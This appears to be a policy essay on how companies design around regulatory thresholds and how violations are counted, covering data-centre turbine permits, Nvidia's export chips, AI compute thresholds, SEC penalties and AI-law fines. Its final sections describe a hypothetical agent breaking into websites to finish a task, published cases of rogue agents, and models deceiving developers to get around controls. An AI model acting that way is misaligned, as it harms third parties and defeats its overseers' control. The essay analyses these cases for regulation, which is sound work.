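Some AI companies build gas plants for their data centres because a grid connection would take too long. These plants emit nitrogen oxides, so the air permit can depend on whether the data centre and the power plant count as one source. The two count as one source if they are in the same industrial grouping, are adjacent and are under common control.

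In December 2025 the EPA launched *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page for data-centre developers that it presented as a way to speed up construction (EPA, 2025). The page mostly gathers older documents, including the 2019 memo that defines "adjacent" as physical proximity alone, the Meadowbrook letter that narrowed the meaning of common control, and guidance on using permit limits to keep a plant's potential emissions below the major-source threshold.

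Suppose a data centre has 18 diesel generators for power cuts, and each emits 20 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. The EPA normally assumes that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year, so each one has the potential to emit 5 tons a year, compared with 87.6 tons if it ran all year. Together, the 18 generators have a potential of 90 tons. A gas plant next door has a limit of 200 tons. If the threshold is 250 tons, each site is a minor source when counted separately, but counted together they have a potential of 290 tons and are a major source.

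The 2019 memo is of limited help to this developer, because a plant across the fence is close by on any reading. It would help more if the developer built the plant a few miles away and ran a cable to it, since the cable would no longer make the two sites adjacent. For a plant next door, ownership matters more. If an independent power company runs the turbines and the data centre cannot dictate that company's pollution controls, the Meadowbrook letter suggests that the plant and the data centre are two separate sources.

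Law firms noticed this quickly. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) told clients that the linked documents explain how to avoid having emissions from nearby sites counted together. Nasi and Wussow (2026), in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, advised developers to pay attention to siting, ownership and emission limits, which could spare a project a review lasting several years. This is good evidence that developers know about the mechanism. But neither article names a project that split its power plant from its data centre for this reason, and independent power companies built plants for other businesses long before AI.

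### Temporary and mobile turbines

A developer doesn't need to split a plant if its turbines fall outside the permit rules. In January 2026 the EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines, including a weaker standard for "temporary" ones. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that a small or medium-sized turbine qualifies if it is used for less than 24 months. An owner may not replace one temporary turbine with another to get around the rules. Without that condition, a data centre could run for almost six years on three successive sets of "temporary" turbines, each on site for just under two years.

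The EPA also suggested that portable turbines might count as nonroad engines, which the Clean Air Act regulates as mobile sources. Their emissions would then not count toward the plant's total. According to Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026), developers could then avoid New Source Review and its requirement for the best available controls. But the exclusion takes effect only if the EPA first adopts emission standards and a certification system for portable turbines, and Clark Hill says this would need a separate rule.

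Manufacturers of mobile turbines would still have to certify that each model met the new standards. That may be enough for one turbine that powers a building site for a few months. It's much less suitable for a large group of turbines in one place, because certification covers each engine separately and doesn't limit their combined emissions.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The main test of these labels concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The dispute began in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its first Colossus data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center alleges that the company installed at least 35 turbines there without the necessary permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in Memphis.

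That same month, an xAI subsidiary bought land a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. The land and the data centre are about a mile apart, on opposite sides of the state line. On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to start with temporary turbines. Four days later the regulator replied that they needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on site for less than twelve months.

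The regulator applied the twelve-month limit to each turbine, not to the plant, so an owner could keep a plant running for years by replacing the turbines. The EPA's later rule on temporary turbines is meant to prevent this.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that the site had 18 turbines by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. By June there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

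The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, estimates that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 64 tons each. Four average turbines would exceed even the 250-ton threshold. To keep all 27 in minor sources, xAI would have had to divide them into about nine groups of three and persuade a regulator that the groups were separate. xAI instead avoided the threshold by calling the turbines mobile.

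The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked the court in May to shut the turbines down until they had permits. It argues that machines of this size are not mobile just because they sit on trailers. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP also considers the turbines' intended length of stay irrelevant, arguing that "intentions aren't grounds for an exemption", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*.

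xAI replied that the turbines were exempt and that it had relied on the state's written decision. It also denied that the statute let the NAACP bring the case, and it called such citizen suits unconstitutional. The federal government took xAI's side in June. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that enforcing federal law is a job for the executive branch, and that the suit threatens the power supply for AI that supports military operations. xAI later told an appeals court that the American military relies on its model Grok for targeting, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports.

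The courts have mostly sided with the NAACP so far. In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The government then filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise but held that the state's view did not bind the court. She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

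xAI's motive is less clear than the mechanism. It applied for a permit for a different set of turbines in August 2025 and received it in March 2026. The first 18 turbines were all powering the data centre by November, so the exemption gave xAI at least four months of extra power. This would have been valuable to any company in a hurry, and xAI had a letter from the regulator telling it that no permit was necessary. Trailer-mounted turbines are also an ordinary rental product, so the trailers are not evidence that anyone designed the plant around the rule.

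The permit, which covers 41 turbines with more pollution controls, shows what regulation might have changed. The NAACP puts their potential emissions at almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of the figure for the 27 unpermitted turbines. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines ran and for how long, but turbines that power a data centre day and night probably come closer to their potential than most plants do. If xAI had waited for the permit, the site's turbines would have emitted nothing in those first months, although the data centre might have drawn more power from plants elsewhere.

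### The July 2026 memo on off-grid plants

A power plant can also avoid some duties by staying off the grid. The Acid Rain Program requires power plants to hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and limits nitrogen oxide emissions from some of them. On 16 July 2026 the EPA issued a memo concluding that the programme does not cover "islanded" plants, which have no connection to the public grid. EPA (2026) says the memo gives data-centre developers more freedom over where and how quickly they build. A plant that later connects to the grid may come under the programme.

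The Acid Rain Program covers generators that had to be reported on a 1990 Department of Energy form, which defines an electric utility as a body that supplies power mainly for public use. The EPA concluded from this that a plant serving only a data centre falls outside the definition. Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a joint letter with NRDC, argues that the form's definition applied only to the form itself. The programme's own rules define a utility as anyone who sells electricity.

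The memo's example is a gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would power only an adjacent data centre with a different owner. Separate ownership can help the two sites be treated as separate sources in air permitting, but it normally means that one company sells power to the other, which could make the plant's owner a utility under the programme's own definition. The EPA's reading removes this drawback, so a developer could separate the two businesses and still avoid the programme. Earthjustice argues that the plant should count as a support facility for the data centre. That would put the two in the same industrial grouping, but they would count as one source only if they were also under common control.

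The memo may not change much for gas plants, which need few allowances because gas contains little sulphur. The programme's monitoring requirements probably matter more to them. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Released Guidance Exempting “Islanded” Power Generation from Acid Rain Program* (2026) notes that the memo is not a formal rule or a decision about any particular plant. States may have their own requirements. The EPA said, without naming them, that several companies and states had asked for clarity, which suggests that some developers were already planning around the rule.

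### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

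Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. By November Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that month that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made a similar change to its faster H100 to produce the H800. The H800 had a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence because it exchanged data more slowly.

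Nvidia's explanation makes the motive much clearer than in the turbine case. The change was lawful, and Nvidia could fairly argue that a numerical limit encourages companies to sell products below it. But the slower connections restricted buyers less than a lower processing score might have. They hinder training one model across thousands of chips, though engineers can partly work around this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

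In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences based on their processing scores alone. It also added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. BIS said it designed this test to pre-empt workarounds, and one obvious workaround was to sell more, smaller chips.

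Suppose an 800-square-millimetre chip scores 6,000, which gives it a density of 7.5. If its maker divides the design into three smaller chips, each scores 2,000 and still has a density of 7.5, so each needs a licence. If the maker divided it into four, each chip would score 1,500 and fall below the minimum of 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips to get the same performance.

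The 2023 rule also created a lower tier, in which exporters had to notify the government before a sale and the government could refuse. This tier covered large chips with a score of at least 2,400 and less powerful chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both limits, with a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 percent under the first, and a density of about 2.9. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

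The government did not require Nvidia to get a licence for the H20 until April 2025. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation but could read its memory faster, which is useful for running a finished model because the chip must keep fetching the weights. The licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

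The government then relaxed its position. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20. In January 2026 BIS began considering licence applications case by case for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, meets both conditions without a redesign.

The effect is harder to judge than the motive. DeepSeek's use of the H800 shows that a chip below the 2022 limits could train a leading model. It doesn't show how much worse V3 would have been without the H800, because DeepSeek might have found other chips or trained a smaller model. A full estimate would also count the benefit of the limits, since the A800 and H800 gave Chinese buyers slower connections between chips, and the H20 gave them much less processing power.

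### Models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

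This is the same figure that California uses to define a frontier model, but a model below it was not necessarily designed to fit under a limit, as the chip was. A training total of 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would suggest that the developer had aimed to stay under the threshold, while a total of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would not. Even a developer that stopped at the higher total might have had another reason.

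Better training methods could explain most of this. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could have an equally capable successor a year later that needed only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The successor would fall below the legal threshold even if nobody at the company had considered the law.

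More efficient methods allow a developer to stay below the threshold, but a company with enough chips for a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could use those methods to train an even stronger model instead. Cost partly explains why it might stay below. At the prices assumed earlier, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $139 million, and the company could use the same chips for experiments or to serve customers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting models also gives a lot of weight to smaller, cheaper ones, which a company may release alongside a flagship model that took far more computation.

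Regulation probably gives Anthropic only a weak reason to keep its models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model is above the line, in which case the company already needs a risk framework in California. Keeping another model below the line would then reduce its obligations much less than keeping the first one below. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still exceed the EU's threshold. Anthropic also publicly supported California's law before it passed, though a company can support a law and still try to reduce its obligations under it.

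A developer close to the threshold could still have a good reason to adjust. If a run was going to finish at 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, stopping 2 percent early would reduce performance very little and could spare the developer from filing a report. California's law took effect in January 2026, so developers had probably planned some of that year's models before it passed. But the 10<sup>26</sup> figure had been in American policy since 2023, and a developer could have expected a later law to use it.

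Other developers' published figures are also inconclusive. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the European threshold and well below the American one. DeepSeek's published details for V3 imply about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the European threshold. Neither figure is close enough to a threshold to suggest that the developer was aiming for it.

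### Why a bunching test would fail

Economists could test for bunching among hog farms because there were thousands of them, but only a few companies train frontier models. Suppose these companies release 12 models in a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. About 5 percent of that range lies between 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, so the expected number of models just below the American threshold is 0.6. Two or more would fall there by chance about one year in nine.

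Three or more would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the models were independent of each other. But one developer may train several models on the same cluster with similar budgets. Compute budgets may also come in standard sizes, as hog barns do. If a company's cluster can perform 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a standard three-month run, its models may use about that much compute with or without a law.

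Measurement errors could also hide a cluster of models just below the threshold or create a false one. The two standard ways to estimate training compute can differ enough to put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Outsiders testing for bunching usually have to rely on estimates. If those are typically too high, as Kaplan says they are for Claude, some models just below the threshold would appear above it. The total also depends on whether it includes teacher models and discarded branches, so a company could move work into an uncounted category and end up far below the threshold, where a bunching test would not detect it.

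Estimating what AI developers would have done without the rule is also harder than it was for farms. Sneeringer and Key could use barns of other sizes and farm censuses from before the 2003 rules as comparisons. Frontier models from three years ago are a poor guide to how much compute a developer would choose today, because methods, chips and prices have changed.

### Records that could show a motive

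A regulator would learn more about a developer's motives by comparing its plans with what it did than by looking only at the final compute total. Suppose a developer approves a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in March and cuts it to 0.95 × 10<sup>26</sup> in October. If the cut follows a memo from its lawyers about the threshold, it is fairly clear that the developer wanted to stay below the threshold. If the cut follows a small experiment showing that the last quarter of the training would add almost nothing, efficiency is the better explanation.

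To make this comparison, a regulator would need several records for every large model, including models below the line:

- the compute budget at the start, with the date of each change and the reason for it;
- the final total, with a margin of error and separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and discarded branches;
- a history showing which saved copies and teacher models went into which released model;
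- cluster logs or cloud bills to check the totals against.

The regulator would also need the same records from before the law, or from developers the law does not affect. It could then test whether developers cut runs planned slightly above the threshold more often than runs planned well above or well below it. The test wouldn't work well with only a handful of runs a year, but records kept over several years would help, and an investigator could learn something from even one case. Leaked records would show competitors how a developer trains its models, so the regulator would probably have to keep them confidential.

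California's transparency reports cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so they omit the models just below the threshold, which are the most useful for testing whether companies have adjusted to it. The EU is better placed to test this because its AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, even for models below the systemic-risk threshold, and the AI Office can request that documentation. The office could then compare models on both sides of the European and American thresholds, but it would still need the developers' plans to find out why they chose the amount of compute they did.

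## What counts as one violation?

After a regulator proves that somebody broke a rule, a court may still have to decide how many times they broke it. US securities law has produced many disputes over this because Congress capped penalties without defining the units the caps apply to. The cap is "for each violation" in court and "for each act or omission" in hearings before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces the law.

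For an individual, the cap in 2023 was roughly $10,000 for an ordinary violation, $100,000 for fraud, and $200,000 for fraud that caused other people substantial losses or a significant risk of them. A court can exceed the cap if the defendant gained more than that amount from the violation.

### Six ways to count one fraud

Suppose the cap is $100,000 and an adviser runs one fraudulent scheme. He makes the same two false statements to 13 investors, breaks three provisions of the securities laws, and makes 40 trades with the investors' money.

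| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme | 1 | $100,000 |
| Each false statement | 2 | $200,000 |
| Each provision broken | 3 | $300,000 |
| Each investor | 13 | $1.3 million |
| Each statement to each investor | 26 | $2.6 million |
| Each trade | 40 | $4 million |

Judges have counted violations by scheme, statement, provision, investor and trade. The SEC has argued that the law also allows the count of 26. Eisenberg's *Calculating SEC Civil Money Penalties* gives a more extreme example, in which a company with 50,000 investors makes four misleading statements in each of eight reports. The cap for companies was then $775,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty is $775,000 if all of this is one course of conduct, and $1.24 trillion if every statement in every report to every investor counts separately.

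When the number of violations determines the penalty, the regulator gains by splitting conduct into more violations, and the defendant wants it counted as fewer. These incentives are the reverse of those in air permitting, where ITC wanted its tanks to count as several small projects and the regulator had reason to add them together.

The SEC does not always use this advantage. In the District of New Hampshire's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Allen R. Smith* (2015), Smith had broken five provisions and helped persuade at least four investors to put in more than $2 million, which they lost. Counting each investor as a violation would have allowed a penalty of at least $600,000, but the SEC asked the judge to find one violation and impose the maximum for it, $150,000. The judge chose $43,342.88, which was Smith's gain plus interest, because Smith had played a secondary role. The count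 limits a penalty only when a judge would otherwise go higher, and this judge wanted to stay below the cap for one violation, so he never decided how many there were.

### Customers, offers, postcodes and months

Donald Fowler, a stockbroker, traded so often in his customers' accounts that the average account needed a return of 142.6 percent to cover its costs. The 13 customers at the centre of his trial lost $467,627. The trial judge imposed the maximum penalty of $150,000 for each customer, or $1.95 million. Fowler argued that he had carried out a single scheme, but the judge found that he had chosen his victims individually. The judge declined to count each trade as a violation because the total penalty would have been more than Fowler could reasonably pay.

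In *SEC v. Fowler* (2021), the Second Circuit upheld the penalty and saw no need to set a maximum number of violations. Counting the scheme as one violation would have capped the penalty at less than a third of what the customers lost, although Fowler also had to give up about $107,600 in gains, plus interest.

A federal judge in Manhattan counted offers instead in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Goldman Sachs & Co. et al* (2014). Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman Sachs banker, had marketed an investment as "selected by ACA", an outside firm. He did not mention that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped choose what went into it. Tourre argued for a single middle-tier penalty of at most $65,000. The SEC listed seven misleading offers and asked for the top-tier maximum of $130,000 for each, $910,000 in total.

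The judge accepted the count of seven violations but not the total penalty. She imposed $130,000 for each of the three offers to people who had invested and lost heavily, and $65,000 for each of the four offers to people who never invested, for a total of $650,000. The penalty tiers let her account for the difference in harm without changing the count. She noted that some courts had counted violations by the number of provisions broken, but the SEC had not asked her to do so.

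The third case concerned Jocelyn Murphy, Sean Murphy and Richard Gounaud, who bought new municipal bonds with another trader's money and resold them without registering as brokers. Cities often give local residents priority when they sell bonds, and Jocelyn Murphy got it by giving false ZIP codes at least 21 times. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. RMR Asset Management Company*, the trial judge fined her $1,761,920, the maximum for 21 frauds.

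For the two men, the judge counted the months in which they had traded without registering. Gounaud's 46 months came to $308,512.80 and Sean Murphy's 65 to $419,090.40, after a 20 percent reduction. Each had made thousands of trades, so counting trades would have allowed penalties in the millions of dollars. Gounaud argued on appeal that "[e]lapsed time is not a violation". The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld all three penalties in *USSEC v. Murphy* (2022), holding that trial judges have discretion over what counts as a violation. The Ninth Circuit (2026) still cited the decision in July 2026 when it reviewed another set of securities penalties.

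### Does elastic counting defeat the caps?

In the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the three traders asked the Supreme Court to take their case. They argued that the SEC can escape any cap by dividing the same conduct into more violations, and that defendants don't learn the number of violations until the end of a case. They considered counting by month especially arbitrary, because Congress specifies daily penalties when it wants penalties to depend on time. The only other defendant whose sole charge was failing to register had settled for about $7,500, while Sean Murphy owed nearly 56 times as much.

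The SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2023) answers that the unit comes from the legal duty. The law forbids each untrue statement and each trade by an unregistered broker, so each one is a violation. If a course of conduct were one violation, someone who made a single illegal trade would face the same maximum as someone who made thousands. The SEC also pointed out that the law sets no minimum penalty. If Gounaud made 2,000 trades, for example, the judge could have reached the same total by imposing a penalty of about $154 for each.

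That answer is more convincing about the result than about the method. If each trade is a violation, counting months is only a convenient way to reach a smaller penalty. Someone planning to trade without registering could not have known that a judge would count by month.

Judges have used different units in other decisions on the same duty to register. Eisenberg describes one case in which an SEC judge treated two years of unregistered brokerage as a single course of action and imposed a $15,000 penalty. In another, a judge counted 12 investors in 19 transactions and imposed a penalty of $840,000. The facts differed, but the law also set no common unit for the judges to use.

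Elastic counting probably matters most in settlements. Suppose the adviser in the example has an even chance of losing in court, and that the judge would impose the maximum if he did. If the law made the scheme the unit, his expected penalty would be $50,000. If the judge were equally likely to count schemes or investors, it would be

0.5 × (0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $1,300,000) = $350,000

The SEC could then ask for up to seven times as much in a settlement, on the same evidence. Judges often stop well below the maximum, which weakens the threat. The other defendants in the Murphy case settled for between $7,500 and $150,000, so anyone facing the SEC can also see that fighting may cost far more. The courts thought it unfair to compare defendants who settled with those who fought, because a settlement is a bargain struck before judgment.

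Eisenberg's review of 28 decisions by the SEC's own judges suggests that they often choose a fair total penalty first and then a count of violations. More than a third of the decisions treated related acts as a single course of conduct. In the case against the brokerage optionsXpress, the SEC's staff multiplied 1,200 violations by $725,000 and said this justified a penalty of $870 million. The judge called a literal reading absurd and imposed $2 million, or $1,667 per violation. She imposed the same $2 million on another defendant with 390 violations, or $5,128 per violation.

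Discretion in counting violations prevents ruinous penalties, but the petition is right that it also weakens the caps, which do little to restrain a judge who wants a larger penalty. However, the petition's remedy, counting a whole course of conduct as one violation, would set the same cap for a long fraud as for a short one unless the defendant had gained enough to trigger the alternative limit.

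### Laws that settle the unit

Both sides in the Murphy dispute relied on *Bittner v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2023. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign bank accounts have to file a yearly report listing them. Alexandru Bittner failed to file proper reports for five years, though not wilfully. The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for "any violation". The government counted 272 entries for accounts over the five years and demanded $2.72 million. The Court ruled five to four that each report counted as one violation, which reduced the penalty to $50,000.

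The majority reasoned that the duty was to file a report, and that Congress had mentioned individual accounts when it set penalties for wilful violations but not for innocent mistakes. The dissenting justices thought the duty was to report each account. The traders' petition cites the decision as a rejection of multiplied penalties, while the government cites it for the principle that the duty determines the unit. The government's reading is stronger, since Bittner still owed five penalties for five bad reports. But the principle does little to settle the unit when the duty itself has two plausible readings, as the Court's split shows.

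Regulators can avoid disputes over the count by stating in the rule what counts as one violation. Erik Ho, an employer, hired 11 workers to renovate a building that contained asbestos and gave them neither training nor respirators. The US Labor Department counted 22 violations, two for each worker. A review commission counted two, because the rules at the time required one training programme and respirators for the workers as a group. The department then rewrote its rules so that each untrained or unprotected worker could count as a separate violation.

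Trade associations challenged the change and lost in *National Association of Home Builders v. OSHA* (2010). The D.C. Circuit held that "to define the violation is to define the unit of prosecution", so a department that could write the duty could also choose the unit. Under the department's manual, inspectors were still to issue one citation in most cases, and one per worker only when an employer's conduct was wilful and egregious.

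Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, people can claim $1,000 from a company that negligently collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that each scan was a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger four times a day for 250 days could claim for 1,000 violations, or $1 million. White Castle estimated that claims on behalf of up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion.

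The court said that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify what it wanted. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law to allow only one recovery per person when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. The same worker can now claim $1,000 for collection, and 9,500 such workers can together claim $9.5 million. A large employer still pays more than a small one, but the amount no longer depends on how often employees clock in.

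### How the SEC counts its own work

Regulators also have a reason to split their work into more units, because Congress and the public judge them partly by how many cases they bring. The SEC reported a record 755 enforcement actions in the 2014 financial year. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, examined 15 years of SEC records and found that many of the actions were the second or third proceeding against the same person for the same misconduct. For example, the SEC would count both a fraud suit against a broker and a follow-up proceeding to bar him from the industry.

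The share of such repeat proceedings rose from 23 to 34 percent over the period. The SEC reported 144 actions over securities offerings for 2010, but 69 of them followed earlier cases, which leaves 75. After adjusting the totals, Velikonja found no growth in the SEC's core enforcement between 2002 and 2014, although the published figures suggested a large increase. Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reports that the enforcement director at the time disagreed with several observations in a draft of the study.

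Follow-up cases still take work, and barring a dishonest broker may protect more people than the original fine. But a total that combines follow-up and original cases doesn't measure how much misconduct the agency has tackled. Velikonja also found that in 2014, while the SEC was promoting its campaign against accounting fraud, it reclassified five cases about missing company reports as accounting violations, as InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions* describes.

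By 2019 the SEC was reporting new cases, follow-up proceedings and late-filing cases separately, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity*. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency still had no written procedure for compiling and checking its published statistics (*Division of Enforcement Should Document Its Procedures for Generating Public Reports*, 2019). The SEC agreed to write one.

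### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The EU AI Act instead ties the maximum fine to the provider's turnover. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

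Suppose a company has $20 billion in turnover, and a court in New York treats every violation after the first as subsequent, even within one case. These are the maximum fines, ignoring exchange rates:

| Violations | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |
| 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $600 million |
| 200 | $200 million | $598 million | $600 million |

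One violation in California would cost this company at most 0.005 percent of its turnover, so a state attorney general who wanted a fine large enough to matter would have a strong reason to split the conduct into many violations. The Commission has little reason to do so, because it can already impose a very large fine for one serious breach. But the maximum is the same for a minor breach, so the company depends on the Commission to keep the fine proportionate. The Act does require the Commission to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

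New York's higher cap applies to "subsequent" violations, which could mean any violation after the first in a lawsuit, or only one that happens after the state has already penalised the company for an earlier violation. Under the second reading, a company with 12 violations in its first case would pay at most $12 million instead of $34 million.

In California, violations include failing to publish a required document, making certain false statements about risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and breaking the company's own risk framework. Most of these have a fairly natural unit, such as one document or one incident report. Breaches of the framework are harder to count because each company writes its own.

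Suppose one company's framework lists 12 tests to run before every release, and another's promises "appropriate testing". Both companies skip all testing for one model. The state could argue that the first company committed 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million, and that the second committed one, with a maximum of $1 million. Companies would then have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones, although precise promises are more useful to the public. The state could avoid this by counting each release without the promised testing as one violation, however many tests the framework lists.

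### One flawed model used a million times

Suppose a flaw in a company's medical model makes it give the wrong dose of a common drug in a million answers. Under SB 53 this would not be a million violations, because the law does not penalise individual answers. If the company had published a false summary of its risk assessment, that summary would be the violation, however many people used the model. This is the approach in *Bittner*.

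What counts as one violation could differ under a law that forbids each harmful or deceptive act towards a customer. Counting every answer as a violation, at $1 million each, would give a maximum penalty of $1 trillion, which is as useless as Eisenberg's $1.24 trillion. Counting each injured person would be more sensible, since someone who received the wrong dose five times is still one patient. The amended Illinois law takes this approach to biometric data.

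An SEC case offers another approach, which suits software well. A clearing firm's compliance officer negligently caused at least 1,500 breaches of short-selling rules over three years. The judge counted four violations, one for each negligent act or omission, such as not calling a meeting of the people responsible. For the medical model, this would mean counting the company's decisions. If the company released the model without testing doses, ignored a hospital's complaint, and kept the model online after confirming the flaw, it would have committed three violations.

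Penalties are supposed to influence what a company controls, such as its testing and its response to complaints, so it makes sense to count the company's decisions as violations rather than each use of the model, which is up to customers. But with a fixed cap of, say, $1 million per decision, a flaw that harmed ten people carries the same maximum penalty as one that harmed ten thousand. Securities law partly solves this by letting a court impose a penalty equal to the defendant's gain. An AI law could do the same, or let the cap rise with the number of people harmed.

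### One agent on several websites

Violations by an AI agent are harder to count because the agent carries out a task in many steps. Suppose a company gives an agent one instruction, and the agent breaks into five websites to complete it. There are five victims but only one instruction and one agent. If the company runs ten copies and each breaks into the same five sites, there are 50 intrusions, though perhaps only one flaw in the model.

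*Fowler* only partly supports counting each website. Each site's owner suffered a separate loss, as Fowler's customers did, but no person at the company chose the five sites. Counting decisions would give one violation if the company had no warning, and more if it let the agent continue after learning about the first intrusion. A law meant to protect website owners could reasonably count each site, while a law about how developers supervise their agents should probably count decisions.

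The duty to report incidents needs its own unit. All five owners need to know what happened, so a report that named only one of them would be inadequate. But 50 separate reports about the same flaw would give the regulator too much paperwork. A single report listing every affected system would avoid both problems. A company that left out four of the sites would then have filed one defective report, which again follows *Bittner*.

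### What does a total of 19 incidents mean?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The total depends on what OpenAI treats as one case. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the cases shared a cause and the rest each had a different one. Counting by cause would then give 17. If one case involved five websites and each of the others affected a different single system, counting by affected system would give 23.

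| What counts as one incident | Total |
|---|---|
| Each underlying cause | 17 |
| Each published case | 19 |
| Each affected system | 23 |

A company that publishes one case for each cause will appear safer than one that publishes a case for each affected system, even if their agents behave the same way. Companies therefore gain from grouping incidents into fewer cases, as defendants do in securities cases. A company's published total may also rise because it searches harder or discloses more, so a low total is not good evidence of safety.

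The trend also depends on which date a chart uses. Most of the 19 cases came from May or June, so a chart by date of publication could show a surge months after the events. A chart by date of occurrence would place the surge in those two months, but it would make recent months look better than they were until the company finished investigating them.

A legal definition can change the total far more than the choice between counting causes and counting cases. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent enters a website without permission and does little damage, the incident could be on OpenAI's list without meeting this definition. California's total for the same company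 and period could therefore be much lower than 19, and both figures would be correct.

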